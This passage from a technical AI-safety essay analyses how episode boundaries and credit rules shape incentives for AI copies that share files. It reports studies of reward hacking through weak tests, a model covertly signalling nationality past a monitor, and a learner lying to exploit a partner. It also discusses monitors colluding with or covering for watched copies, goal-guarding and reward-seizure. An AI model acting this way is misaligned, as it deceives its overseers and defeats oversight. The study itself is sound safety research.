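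Random events that affect several copies at once don't turn this noise into a signal. Sakib studied groups of runs in which the same tool calls fail for every run, so their rewards rise and fall together. He proved that the average update is still correct if the method compares each run with the mean of the others, because each run samples its own actions separately. The proof doesn't cover dividing by the group's standard deviation, which depends on the run's own reward.

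Sharing the randomness that picks the actions is different because, unlike noise, its effect doesn't average out with more data. In the earlier example of two sealed repositories with one seed, team credit pushed A towards a useless action at 0.25 per round. If the copies share a seed in only a fraction s of rounds, the average push is 0.25s, or 0.025 if s is 0.1. A small amount of seed-sharing can therefore determine A's behaviour wherever A's own rewards leave it indifferent.

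Pooling data from a changing policy produces the same kind of false signal without any shared seed. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, built a game in which an agent faces its own previous action. Cooperating costs the agent half a point now and brings it one point at the next step:

| | Agent defects now | Agent cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
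| It defected last time | −½ | −1 |
| It cooperated last time | ½ | 0 |

Suppose a dataset pools equal amounts of data from two periods, one in which the policy cooperated 90% of the time and one in which it cooperated 10% of the time. In this dataset, an agent that cooperates now had cooperated at the previous step in 82% of cases, compared with 18% for an agent that defects now. The average reward is −0.18 for cooperating and −0.32 for defecting, so cooperating looks better by 0.14, although within each period it is worse by 0.5. Cooperating goes with higher reward in the pooled data without causing it, because most cooperative actions come from the period in which predecessors usually cooperated.

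A method that averages reward by action over the whole pool will treat the 0.14 as the benefit of cooperating, and Q-learning can make this mistake. So will a policy-gradient update that treats the pool as fresh data. If the policy now cooperates half the time, the update pushes it towards cooperating by 0.035 on average. Correcting for the old data with probability ratios changes this to −0.125, a push away from cooperating, which matches the result with fresh data. Developers would create a similar pool if they trained a team of coding copies on several months of logs. Suppose the policy tidied more in March, and the March test suites happened to be easier. Without the ratios, the update would attribute the higher reward from easier tests to tidying.

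### A finished copy whose files the next copy reads

When A stops and B starts later on the same files, own-return credit ends with A's last reward, so A gets no credit for its effect on B's score. The uncredited effect grows with the number of successors. In the earlier example of a long line of copies, each handover keeps nine tenths of the effect of A's tidying. Suppose every copy earns 0.5 more when it finds the file tidy. Tidying then lowers A's own reward by 1 and raises its successors' rewards by 5 in total. If developers credit A with its first successor's gain, A still loses 0.5 on average by tidying. With two successors' gains it loses 0.05, and with three it gains about 0.36. Crediting A with three successors' gains is therefore enough to train it to tidy, even though the causal episode never ends.

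Krueger and colleagues create the same situation deliberately, with a technique called context swapping. They rotate several learners through parallel copies of an environment, so a learner that makes a sacrifice moves on before it pays off, and the next learner to arrive collects the benefit. Swapping changes who receives the later reward but not how much the action affects the environment. If the developers also keep the best-scoring learners and discard the rest, the sacrifice hurts the learner even more, because it raises a rival's score.

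Once copy A has finished, the rewards it is credited with match the rewards it affects if, before copy B starts, the developers restore everything B will read. They also match if A's credit extends to the last reward its files can influence. In a repository without resets, this second option is practical only with a cutoff, which leaves out some of A's effect, however small.

### Copies that compete for a fixed supply

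Suppose a test machine has a fixed number of minutes each round and a copy's reward is the number of minutes it gets. Copy A can jump the queue, which lowers its reward by 0.2 but gains it one minute that copy B would have had. Own-return credit gives queue-jumping an advantage of 0.8. Team credit gives it −0.2, because B loses the minute that A gains. If the shared policy learns to jump the queue, every copy loses 0.2 and on average gains no minutes.

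With a hundred copies in the queue, the other 99 share B's loss, and each loses about a hundredth of a minute. A developer who dropped effects smaller than 0.05 from A's causal episode would drop all these effects, although together they equal what A took. Small effects on many copies need to be added up before anyone decides they don't matter.

Own-return credit covers everything A affects here only when the machine has minutes to spare, because then A's extra minute takes nothing from anyone else. When minutes are scarce, the developers have to credit A with the whole queue's rewards to cover its effects. Penalizing A for the minutes it takes from others would produce the same behaviour without changing whose rewards it receives.

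### A baseline that averages over other copies

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular method for training language models, samples several answers to one prompt and scores each against the group's average. *CoRPO* (2025) writes the credit for answer i as

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j$$

where G is the number of answers. The average serves as the baseline, so every answer's update contains every other answer's reward, with a negative weight. Usually this is harmless. Schulman and colleagues prove that a baseline may depend on anything the action doesn't influence, and an answer to a maths problem doesn't influence the marks that other answers get.

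That condition fails when two copies share a repository. Suppose the developers use the average of A's and B's rewards as the baseline, so that A's credit is half of A's reward minus half of B's. At m = 2, tidying gives A a credit of (1 − 3)/2 = −1, and leaving the file untidied gives it (0 − 1)/2 = −0.5. Training therefore pushes A to leave the file untidied, although tidying would have raised A's reward by 1 and B's by 2. At m = 0, the push against tidying is 1.5, compared with 1 under own-return credit.

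Every reward that A affects now has a non-zero weight, so the credited episode contains the whole causal episode, but A still learns to work against B. Knowing which rewards are credited isn't enough to predict behaviour, because their weights can be negative.

Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, prove a general version of this. If every member of a group of K affects the others in the same way, the average update credits each member with

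$$\text{its own reward} + \alpha \times \text{its effect on the others' rewards}$$

where this α is a weight, unrelated to the learning rate. The weight is 1 under team credit and 0 under own-return credit. With a group average as the baseline, it is −1/(K − 1). Training then pays each member for beating the others, and lowering their rewards is one way to do that. Gao and colleagues call this a zero-sum tournament. When members compete for a fixed total, the tournament strengthens the competition by a factor of K/(K − 1). In a group of two, a minute that A takes from B at no cost counts double.

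A and B play different roles, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover them, but the arithmetic for A's choice works the same way. If the group also contains copies in sealed repositories, the advantage of tidying at m = 2 is 1 − 3/K, which is −0.5 for a group of two, zero for three and 0.625 for eight. As the group grows, the advantage approaches the +1 of own-return credit, not the +3 of team credit. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't help. In a group of two, dividing leaves only the sign of the difference between the rewards, and B's reward is higher whether or not A tidies, so A's average update is zero.

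Gao and colleagues tested the theory on a 9-billion-parameter language model that had to answer survey questions as a randomly chosen adult from a given country. The model gave two samples per question, and the reward favoured matching the real spread of opinion and penalised samples that gave the same answer, so each sample's reward depended on the other sample. GRPO drove the model to the majority answer, and its squared error against the survey results, on questions it hadn't trained on, rose from 0.20 before training to 0.49. Giving the effect on the other sample a weight of 1 cut the error to 0.08.

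A baseline from rounds that A can't affect avoids the problem and gives A ordinary own-return credit. For developers who want A to care about B's reward as well, Gao and colleagues subtract what the group would have earned without the sample in question. In the repository, A's credit would be the pair's total minus the 1 that B earns by rewriting an untouched file. At m = 2, A gets 3 for tidying and 0 for leaving, so tidying has the same advantage as under team credit, with less noise. Gao and colleagues can calculate the group's total without a sample using almost no extra computation, because their rewards mostly come from comparing pairs of texts. In a repository, developers would have to run B again on the file as A found it.

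## Which boundary learners follow in experiments

In theory, an ordinary policy-gradient update responds only to rewards that training credits to an action and that the action can change. Real training often adds other mechanisms, such as selection between learners or value estimates built from old data. Krueger and colleagues published what they call the first tests of how these mechanisms change what a learner pursues. In the game described earlier, an agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step and one that always defects averages −½, because each cooperative move costs half a point now and adds one point at the next step.

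The discount is zero, so the next reward belongs to the action's causal episode but not to its credited episode. A learner that follows the credited episode defects, and one that follows the causal episode cooperates. Krueger and colleagues hoped for defection because they wanted to keep systems from profiting by changing their own future inputs, as when a news recommender raises its accuracy by making its readers easier to predict. They deliberately kept the game small, since in a larger one a learner might fail to cooperate only because it never worked out how.

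The policy is tiny too. It sees nothing, and one adjustable number sets its probability of defecting. The researchers trained it in several ways:

| Training scheme | What the scheme counts | What the learners did |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, discount zero | the current reward, for the current action | defected in almost every run |
| The same, inside an outer REINFORCE loop | the sum of the last T rewards, for the weights | cooperated, but only if T was above 1 |
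| The same, inside population-based training | the last reward of every T steps, for the weights | often cooperated if the population was large and T small, even at T = 1 |
| Q-learning, discount zero | the average past reward of each action | cooperated in some runs |

### Selection between whole learners

Population-based training runs many learners at once, each in its own copy of the environment. After every T steps, it ranks them, overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly changes each learner's learning rate. REINFORCE pushes each learner towards defection, while the ranking pushes the population away from it. The ranking often had the stronger effect when the researchers used large populations (they tried up to 1,000 learners) and small values of T.

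They propose two reasons. One is that the outer loop works on a longer time scale. If it evaluates a learner over several steps, the evaluation includes the later benefit of cooperating. To isolate this effect, they replaced the ranking with a second REINFORCE loop that adjusted the weights to raise the sum of the last T rewards. The learners then cooperated only when T was above 1, as expected if the benefit arrives one step late.

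That doesn't explain why population-based training produced cooperation at T = 1, where the ranking uses a single reward. The other reason they give is a correlation between a learner's current policy and the state it finds itself in. Suppose a learner cooperates with probability p and had the same p one step ago. Its average reward is

$$p - \tfrac12 p - \tfrac12 = \tfrac12 p - \tfrac12$$

The first p comes from the learner's previous move, and −½p comes from its present one. If only the present decision changes, the first term stays the same and the reward falls as p rises. But the ranking compares learners with different policies. A learner with p = 0.9 averages −0.05 and one with p = 0.1 averages −0.45, so the ranking favours cooperators even though cooperating lowers a learner's reward in the step being ranked. As in the dilemma between two copies, changing the decision and changing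 the policy have opposite effects on reward. An outer loop that copies whole sets of weights responds to the effect of changing the policy.

Krueger and colleagues give an example with five learners and no inner training. All five cooperate and earn 0 until one switches to defecting. It earns ½, because its previous move was to cooperate, and the ranking copies it over another learner. The copy then earns ½ too, but the original earns −½, because its previous move was to defect. They say the cycle repeats from there, but if we continue the arithmetic, both defectors earn −½ at the next step while the three cooperators still earn 0, so the ranking starts to overwrite the defectors. By the end of the fifth step no defectors are left, because each one gains only once from the cooperation before it and loses ½ at every later step.

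The same effect appeared in a prediction task. A learner guesses two numbers, each zero on average, and a guess above 0.5 for one of them removes the randomness from the other at the next step. Plain gradient training kept guesses close to zero, but when population-based training was added around it, learners often guessed above 0.5, accepting a larger error now for a smaller one at the next step. Another experiment simulated a news service in which users became more interested in whatever topic the system ranked first, and returned more often the more they liked that topic. Population-based training raised accuracy faster, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. This extra drift appeared only among learners with accuracy above about 60%, and below that level population-based training caused less drift than ordinary training.

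So when copies share a repository, a developer can't determine the episode boundary from the update rule alone. Suppose each copy's updates use only its own score, but the developers keep whichever version of the model leaves the whole project in the best condition after a month. The updates would discourage a copy from tidying the repository for its successors, while the monthly selection would favour versions that tidy. Which effect is stronger depends on how often the developers select and how many versions they choose from.

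### Estimates from old data

Q-learning has no outer loop, and at discount zero it credits each action with only the current reward. It still cooperated in some runs. In the paper's main text, the agent cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time in three of five runs. The appendix adds twenty-five runs, which lowers the rate to ten failures of this kind in thirty.

Both counts come from runs in which the researchers gave the agent an invented memory of defecting and earning −½, and made its first step follow a cooperative one. Without such a start, the agent always learned to defect. Once cooperation began, it lasted, and the researchers still saw it in runs of 50,000 steps, compared with 3,000 in the original runs.

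Here the estimates are averages of the rewards that followed each action, and the agent acts at random a tenth of the time. In the runs that settled on defecting, the estimates were about −0.45 for defecting and −0.92 for cooperating. In the runs that mostly cooperated, both were around −0.07. A cycle would explain why they were nearly equal. While the agent mostly cooperates, a random defection usually earns ½, so the estimate for defecting rises until it exceeds the estimate for cooperating. The agent then switches to defecting, earns ½ once and −½ from then on, and the estimate for defecting falls until the agent cooperates again. The −½ rewards that end each spell of defection result from the agent's own earlier moves, and they affect the estimates only because the averages mix data from different phases of the policy.

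### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping as a remedy, which passes the benefit of a cooperative move to the next learner to arrive. Learners move to the next environment at every step. With N learners and N environments, each learner returns to its starting environment after N steps, and N has to be larger than the interval between selections. Swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level of plain REINFORCE in both outer-loop experiments, and it removed majority cooperation from every Q-learning run.

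It left some cooperation in small populations with short intervals between selections. With ten learners and a selection after every step, cooperation still reached 20 percent. The researchers note these exceptions but don't explain them. With so few learners and such frequent copying, a policy may spread by chance.

The method also assumes that the environment copies don't influence each other. This is true of separate simulations, but not of coding agents that share a test server or a package store, because an agent could benefit in one repository from an investment it made in another. In the simulated news service, the method left the drift caused by population-based training about the same, and without population-based training it mainly slowed learning. Krueger and colleagues think it doesn't suit that setting because the user populations diverge, so a learner that has adapted to one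 does badly on the next. Repositories would diverge in much the same way.

### Language models that play their own copies

Results from a policy with a single adjustable number are weak evidence about language models, which start training with habits learned from human text. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested whether those habits protect them. They trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families in self-play, where a model meets the latest version of itself, on three games in which each player can gain at the other's expense.

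In the game Trust-and-Split, each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values each coin at 1. Each player sends one message, and then both say at the same time how many coins they want. If they ask for more coins in total than there are, the game divides the coins in proportion to the requests. With ten coins, the pair does best if both tell the truth and the player with the winning hand takes everything, which gives that player 100 and averages 50 each over many rounds. If both always ask for everything, one gets 50 and the other 5, for an average of 27.5.

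The researchers used two credit rules in the same game. Under own-return credit, every model family learned to play greedily in all three games, including those that started out more cooperative. In Trust-and-Split, the models truthfully told each other which hand they held and then asked for all the coins. Under team credit, copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to share almost perfectly. A player's request affects both players' coins under both rules, so the change in behaviour came from the change in credit.

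Their baseline for a player's return in one game is the same player's returns in other games run from the same starting conditions. This makes the comparison cleaner than the usual group average would, because the player's moves can't change any of the rewards in the baseline, so training doesn't reward a copy for harming its partner.

Copies trained on the team's total did badly once they met anyone else. The table gives average rewards per round in Trust-and-Split, where Advantage Alignment is a third credit rule:

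| First player | Second player | First player's reward | Second player's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own-return credit | Own-return credit | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Team credit | Team credit | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Team credit | Own-return credit | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Own-return credit | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Team credit | 44.9 | 37.1 |

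Advantage Alignment credits player 1's move at step t with

$$A^1_t + \beta\gamma\, A^2_t \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{\,t-k} A^1_k$$

Each A is an advantage, which is how much a player's return exceeded the baseline, and β sets how much weight player 2 gets. When player 1 has recently done better than expected, the sum is positive and the update reinforces moves that help player 2. The sum turns negative when player 1 has been doing badly, and the update then reinforces moves that hurt player 2. Player 2's rewards are always in the credited episode, but the sign of their weight depends on the history of the game, which produces something close to tit-for-tat. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the average reward was 2.96 with this term and 1.0 without it.

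Piche and colleagues report that two of their eight training runs still ended in greedy play, and that a model from another family, trained with the same settings, began producing malformed output after about 400 steps. The method also needs both players' rewards during training. A developer has these when the copies belong to one project, but may not when they belong to different companies. All the games have two players.

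They also trained a model against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B running with little reasoning effort. Within about 50 steps, the learner began to exploit it. The learner sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, which made it seem to be the player who valued the coins more, and the frozen model accepted this and asked for less. The false note in the repository game has the same structure, because the credited reward depends on another agent's choice and a lie changes that choice. The lie about scissors worked because the partner was fixed and credulous. A learner trained against a frozen Advantage Alignment model found no similar way to exploit it and learned to cooperate.

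### Training against a copy and talking about decision theory

A 2026 research note, *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, examines the model's stated beliefs as well as its behaviour. The researchers trained Kimi K2.6, Moonshot AI's language model, on 32 prompts, each describing a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against another instance of the same model. The prompts don't name the game, but present it as two stallholders setting prices, two climbers, or two poets whose haikus may or may not mention a river. Half of the prompts use the payoffs of the two-copy dilemma, where a copy gives up 1 to give the other 2. In the other half, the payoff for defecting against a cooperator is 10 instead of 2.

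Each prompt was given a group of 16 answers, and each answer was graded by the points it would earn on average against the other 15. Training then credited each answer with its grade minus the group's average. With the two-copy payoffs, switching from defecting to cooperating lowers an answer's own grade by 1 and raises the other grades by 2 in total, so the group's average rises by 1/16. The answer's credit therefore falls by 17/16, nearly all of it from the answer's own loss. Training thus favours defecting, as own-return credit does in the two-copy dilemma, and once the whole group defects, every grade is 0.

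The researchers trained for 70 steps, by which point the policy had converged. In the published sample answers for the stallholders, the model at the first step and at step 35 reasons that a copy will choose as it does, and holds its price. At step 70 it recognizes that the other vendor is an identical instance but cuts its price anyway, because a lower price earns more whatever the other does.

The change carried over to questions about philosophy. When asked for the correct decision theory in 1,000 samples, the trained model was 3.4 times as likely as the original to name causal decision theory. The models also answered the attitude questions from DTBench, a set of 130 questions whose answers agree with causal decision theory, evidential decision theory, both or neither. Twenty-four answers went from agreeing only with evidential decision theory to agreeing only with causal decision theory,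 and two went the other way. The net shift was about a third of the answers that had been purely evidential. Only three of the 24 concerned prisoner's dilemmas against copies, and others involved predictors, stag hunts or groups of several people.

It is doubtful how far this amounts to a new belief. When the researchers asked whether cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational, the model answered yes in 18 of 20 samples after training and in none before. When they asked whether the forum LessWrong, which favours cooperating, recommends irrational behaviour in that dilemma, it answered yes in none of 20 samples before or after training. One commenter on the note suspects that models mostly report what they think the questioner wants to hear. The researchers claim only to have shown that the effect is possible. They chose a very simple environment and a design that made the effect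 easy to observe, and they have no good estimate of its size in production training. They expect the pressure to be weaker and noisier in ordinary multi-agent tasks, and think developers might easily override it with other training.

Some readers objected that a training method that lowers the average reward must be broken. The researchers answered that standard methods improve a policy against copies held fixed, and that the final model would score higher than the original against the same opponent. A developer who wants a high average in self-play can reinforce the team's total reward instead, which the researchers think companies probably do when they train one model to direct several others. Their appendix also gives a case in which good reasoning alone doesn't keep a model cooperating through training. A model that picks the policy it would want every copy to follow always cooperates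 when defecting against a cooperator earns 2, so training has no defecting answers to reinforce. If defecting earns 4, however, a shared probability p of cooperating gives each copy an average reward of 3p − 2p², which is highest at p = 0.75. A quarter of the answers then defect, and training reinforces them.

Work that optimises prompts or strategies, which need not change the weights, has given similar results. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) mentions an experiment in which prompts evolved under individual selection ended in defection, while prompts evolved under group selection stayed cooperative. Group selection counts the other players' rewards, which individual selection leaves out. But counting more players' rewards doesn't always raise the total. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), researchers used two methods to optimise a small Qwen model towards a social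 objective in four games. In a game where players draw on a limited common resource, the team success rate rose from 0 to 85 percent with one method and 72 percent with the other. In a trust game, the model learned, in every state, to make the choice the researchers scored as best, yet measured social welfare fell from 93.5 to 60.1 percent.

### Crediting one step at a time

Developers can also narrow the credited episode to a single step and let an overseer's judgement stand in for everything later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested this on a single model working through several steps. Its steps are related much as successive copies are, because what the model writes at one step changes what it can earn at the next. Their method chooses the action that maximises

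$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves later prospects. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds the later rewards themselves. The researchers prove that an ordinary agent can have a control incentive on all later states and rewards, while a MONA agent has one only on the current state, reward and approval.

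In two experiments, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, was trained on two-step tasks. Both training methods used the same scores at each step, but only ordinary training carried the second step's score back to the first.

In the programming task, the model first writes tests for a problem and then writes code. It earns one score for valid, correct tests and another for code that passes its own tests. Easy tests raise the second score, so ordinary training reinforces them, and the model learned to write tests so simple that poor code could pass them. Its measured reward rose while its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the code was better. The researchers checked that both models had tried the easy-test strategy during training, and only ordinary training reinforced it.

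The loan task hides the connection between steps. The model rewrites an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects it from the rewritten text alone. A monitoring model lowers the reward for any mention of nationality. In the artificial data, nationality always predicts the right answer, and the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicts it 70 percent of the time. The ordinarily trained model scored higher than it could have without nationality, yet the monitor almost never caught it. The model had learned to signal nationality through tone, describing an English applicant's finances more sceptically than a Welsh applicant's identical finances. When the researchers swapped the nationality labels and changed nothing else, the ordinarily trained model's score dropped sharply, while the MONA model's score hardly changed.

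The third environment is a small grid where an agent earns 1 for pushing a block into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a block go in, so an agent that first blocks the camera can score twice. The researchers could set how many future steps training credited. With a horizon of one step, the agent pushed in a single block as intended, but with long horizons it learned to block the camera. Approval came from the value estimates of a well-behaved policy. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, there was a horizon long enough for the agent to learn the task but too short for it to learn to block the camera.

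The most useful result for copies is one where MONA failed. In the loan task, the researchers replaced the overseer's judgement with a calculation that looks harmless. They had a frozen model make a decision based on the rewritten application, then used the score of that decision as the approval for the rewriting. The trained model still received only one number for one step, but that number now depended on what another model did with the text. The trained model learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summary, and the frozen model responded to it. The update rule doesn't refer to a later step, yet the credited episode now included the frozen model's decision. The same would happen if a developer scored copy A by letting a frozen copy B finish the job and checking B's result. Freezing B stops the two from learning a code together, but A can still learn whatever B already responds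 to.

A related run separated these two possibilities. With the decision-maker frozen, ordinary training first found a trick that needs little cooperation between the steps, and later found a better one that requires both steps to change.

Farquhar and colleagues describe several limits of the method. It doesn't stop a hack that fits inside one step, such as code that checks for the expected test inputs and returns memorised answers. It can also reduce performance, because an agent won't learn a good plan if its overseer doesn't see why the plan is good, and they don't recommend it for current systems. Finally, it removes only the incentive that reinforcement learning creates for multi-step hacks. A model that had picked up the relevant goals elsewhere could still pursue them across steps, even though no update had ever credited it for that.

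## Which definition each myopia argument needs

Writers on AI safety use the claim that a system is myopic to support at least four conclusions: that training doesn't push the system to care about anything beyond its episode, that its copies won't help or cover for one another, that nothing outside the episode will be harmed, and that the system won't use other agents to get what it wants. With one agent and a clean reset, these conclusions are easy to conflate because a single episode boundary seems to work for all of them. When copies share files, the conclusions need different boundaries.

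### No push to care beyond the episode

The argument about training is short:

- A training process changes a model only in response to a definite set of rewards.
- An outcome that can't alter any of those rewards can't lead training to favour one action over another.
- Training therefore gives the model no push to care about that outcome.

The set here is the credited episode plus any rewards the developers use to decide which versions of the model to keep. The argument applies to a month-long episode as much as to a five-minute one. Carlsmith imagines month-long episodes, in which training penalises a model for ignoring what its action will cause a month later. Even then, he points out, no training process on Earth can penalise a model for neglecting distant galaxies in the year five trillion.

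The argument fails if "episode" means the causal episode. In the repository game with no bonus and own-return credit, B's score is in A's causal episode, but the updates push A to leave the file untidy, so training doesn't push A to care about everything in that episode. The argument would still be right about outcomes beyond the causal episode, but A can't change those anyway.

Resets don't reliably show where an episode ends either. Suppose the developers restore the repository every midnight, score each copy on its own ten-minute task, and at the end of each month keep the better of two versions of the model. The updates depend on results over ten minutes and the monthly choice depends on results over a month, so neither matches the day-long episode that the resets suggest. Finding the real boundary requires reading the code that computes the credit, checking what any critic learned to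 predict, and asking how the developers choose between versions.

Transcripts can also be misleading about where an episode begins and ends. A 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical writing on AI safety, defines an episode as the set of actions that share reward with the current one. If developers ask a model to confess to any cheating after it finishes a task, and score the confession separately, the confession is a separate episode even though it is in the same transcript. Several transcripts can also form a single episode if the work in them earns one shared reward.

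That second case matters for copies. If a hundred copies work on a project for a month and the developers credit every action with the project's final score, each action's credited episode covers the whole month and all hundred copies. Carlsmith notes that a model seeking reward within a month-long episode would have a reason to support any attempt to seize the reward process that yields reward within the month. If tasks last ten minutes and each copy is credited only with its own return, such an attempt would have to succeed in ten minutes and increase the reward of the copy that made it. The argument is valid in both cases, but it rules out far less when the credited episode is longer and covers more copies.

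It also concerns pressure rather than results, which was the core of the objection to Carlsmith's phrase "by definition". Carlsmith suspects that longer episodes make goals without a time limit more likely. A model trained over a month gets used to reasoning about distant consequences and better at predicting them, so less would have to change for it to care about even later ones. He also has what he calls a hazy intuition that a model trained to care about a whole year might go on to care about the indefinite future, but he doesn't know how to justify it, since "five minutes" doesn't seem a much simpler idea than "a month".

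Short episodes don't necessarily avoid the problem. When a company rewards each day's actions for their long-term promise, as in Carlsmith's earlier example, the overseers' judgement determines how far ahead the model learns to think. He adds that such judgements are noisier than real outcomes. The overseers may see that the model's actions look good for the company in three years but miss the harm those actions will do to others, and so fail to distinguish between several long-term goals that would produce the same actions. Carlsmith concludes that training for long-term goals by either route makes the model more likely to develop goals that extend beyond the episode.

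### Copies will not help or cover for one another

This conclusion needs more than the credit rule. It rests on three premises:

- Training credits each copy's actions with that copy's rewards only.
- No other copy's later choice affects those rewards.
- The model has learned to want what training credited, and nothing wider.

If all three hold, a copy has no reason to give up reward for another copy or to risk its own reward by hiding another's misconduct.

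Suppose copy A writes code with a deliberate flaw and copy B checks it. B earns 1 if the developers judge its verdict correct and 0 if they don't. If B reports the flaw, the developers recognise it with probability 0.9. If B calls the code clean, they find the flaw themselves with probability 0.3. B therefore earns 0.9 on average for reporting the flaw and 0.7 for calling the code clean, so own-return credit trains B to report it.

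Now suppose A earns 1 unless the developers recognise the flaw, and training credits B with both copies' rewards. Reporting gives B 0.9 + 0.1 = 1 and silence gives it 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4, so training teaches B to keep quiet. A monitor that is myopic in the causal sense weighs every reward it can affect, including A's, which depends on B's verdict. The same sums therefore apply to it, so using the causal definition of an episode reverses the argument's conclusion.

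Even when own-return credit leaves B indifferent to A, B may still stay silent about A's attacks. The 2026 post on the Alignment Forum argues that a monitor seeking reward only on its own episode probably won't collude with the copy it watches, but that this may change once attacks become too subtle for developers to confirm. If developers recognise a reported flaw only 40 percent of the time and find an unreported one 5 percent of the time, B earns 0.4 on average by reporting and 0.95 by staying silent. B then stays silent to increase its own reward, which also happens to benefit A.

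Feedback from another copy is a separate risk. The monitored copy might persuade the monitor that it will reward the monitor's silence once it is in control. If the monitor believes this and cares about the later reward, the premise that no other copy affects its rewards fails. The post's author is unsure how much to worry. Such a reward would take almost none of the successful copy's resources, but a monitor may be too short-sighted to care about it. The author suggests that developers might delete the monitors' transcripts so that nobody could later train on those decisions.

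When agents meet repeatedly, an agent's action can affect its own later reward through the other's response, even if neither has promised anything. In AI safety via debate, a proposal in which two models argue before a human judge, each debater is supposed to expose the other's errors. *Non-myopia stories* treats a series of such debates as a prisoner's dilemma, in which debaters that care about later rounds could cooperate instead of exposing each other's errors. Own-return credit doesn't prevent this if it extends over several debates, because each debater's later score then depends on how its opponent responds to what it does now.

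A copy might also cooperate while caring only about its own episode, if it reasons about the policy it shares with others. In an example from *Open Problems with Myopia*, pressing a button earns an agent 1 in the current episode and costs 10 in the next. If every agent presses, each gets 1 − 10 = −9. If none does, each gets 0. An agent might therefore accept a deal in which it refrains if and only if its predecessor refrains, because the deal raises its reward in its own episode from −9 to 0. A causal reasoner would refuse, since its predecessor has already acted and pressing still earns 1. So the argument also depends on an assumption about how the copies reason, which neither definition of the episode specifies.

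### When training can tell narrow goals from wide ones

The hardest premise to check is that the model has learned nothing wider. A 2026 LessWrong post compares two kinds of model that want reward for its own sake. An on-episode reward seeker wants the reward that reinforces its current action, while a beyond-episode reward seeker wants reward for a larger "self", such as every instance running on the same weights. The second kind would probably cooperate across copies, and the post treats it as essentially a schemer.

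The post suggests that models may start out with the wider goal. Training text usually refers to an AI system by name, in the singular, and developers then train a consistent character into all its instances. When such a model begins to seek reward, it may count the rewards of every instance as its own. The evidence offered is one transcript, in which a model deliberately trained to cheat for reward was asked to write instructions for a cheating detector. The model quietly weakened the instructions, although the detector would never judge that piece of work. The post calls this weak evidence because the model was trained to cheat.

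Training can correct the wider goal only if acting on it costs reward. A variation on the repository game shows when it does. Suppose A wants its own reward plus λ times B's, where λ is a number between 0 and 1. Training uses own-return credit, there is no bonus, and B always makes its best choice. Tidying costs A 1 and raises B's reward from 1 to 3, so to A it is worth

$$-1 + 2\lambda$$

A tidies if λ is above one half. Training then lowers A's chance of tidying, because A gets a credit of −1 for it. If λ is below one half, A leaves the file alone, as an entirely selfish copy would, and training has nothing to correct.

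When the copies work in sealed repositories, A can't change B's reward. The term with λ is then the same whatever A does, so even λ = 1 doesn't change A's choices. This illustrates the post's main point, that training penalises wider concern only where episodes are in causal contact. In isolated training, narrow and wide goals lead to the same behaviour, and the difference may show only when the developers let the copies share files.

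Detecting weak concern for other copies requires carefully chosen cases. If helping lowers A's reward by c and raises B's by b, A helps when λb is greater than c, where λ is the weight A gives to B's reward. When b is 2, the developers can detect λ = 0.1 only in a case where c is less than 0.2. But c is also the training penalty for helping, so the cases that reveal the weakest concern also discourage it the least.

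The researchers expect contact to become more common, because companies want copies that can work together on shared code and will probably score each copy on its own part. They say the resulting penalties might shrink a model's wider goal to its own episode, or might teach the model goal-guarding, which means behaving selfishly during training so that the updates don't change its goal. Either response would remove the behaviour that the developers can see.

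The two goals are so similar that a small change to the weights could turn one into the other. This helps training narrow a wide goal, but it could also let a narrow one widen later. On-episode seekers have no stake in reaching deployment, so they are more likely to reveal themselves if developers offer them a real chance to seize their reward. Developers who discard the models that fail such tests may keep the ones that hide.

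For models in the near future, the researchers tentatively estimate a 55 percent chance of an on-episode seeker, 25 percent for a beyond-episode seeker that guards its goal and 20 percent for one that doesn't. They favour the on-episode seeker because they doubt that near-future models will guard their goals well and expect some contact between training episodes. These numbers are judgements rather than measured rates, and they cover only these three kinds of reward seeker. Taken at face value, they imply a 45 percent chance that the copies' concern extends beyond what training credited.

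A goal could also be narrower than the episode. The Alignment Forum post describes an agent that seeks only the return on its current action. If training gives one reward at the end, every action has the same return, so this agent behaves the same as one that seeks the whole episode's reward. The two can differ when rewards arrive along the way. Suppose a copy gets a reward of 1 at step 1 by rigging a test. At step 2, it can give up 0.1 of reward to hide the rigging and stop the developers from revising the first reward to zero. A copy that seeks the whole episode's reward will hide the rigging, but one that seeks only the return on its current action won't, because that return usually counts rewards only from the current step onward.

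This selfishness inside a single copy might be useful, since one action is rarely enough to take over anything. Developers could encourage it by giving each action its own approval score, as MONA does. The post's author is not very reassured, because actions that gained control of the reward could reward the earlier ones while giving up almost nothing, so even slight regard for one another might be enough for them to collude. The author also finds the idea less plausible when each action is a single token.

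### Nothing outside the episode will be harmed or changed

Someone worried about side effects wants a stronger promise than a lack of motive:

- Every effect of the agent's actions falls inside its episode.
- Whatever lies outside the episode therefore stays as it would have been without those actions.

The first statement is true by definition for the causal episode, but it is false for the credited episode whenever an action affects something that training doesn't credit.

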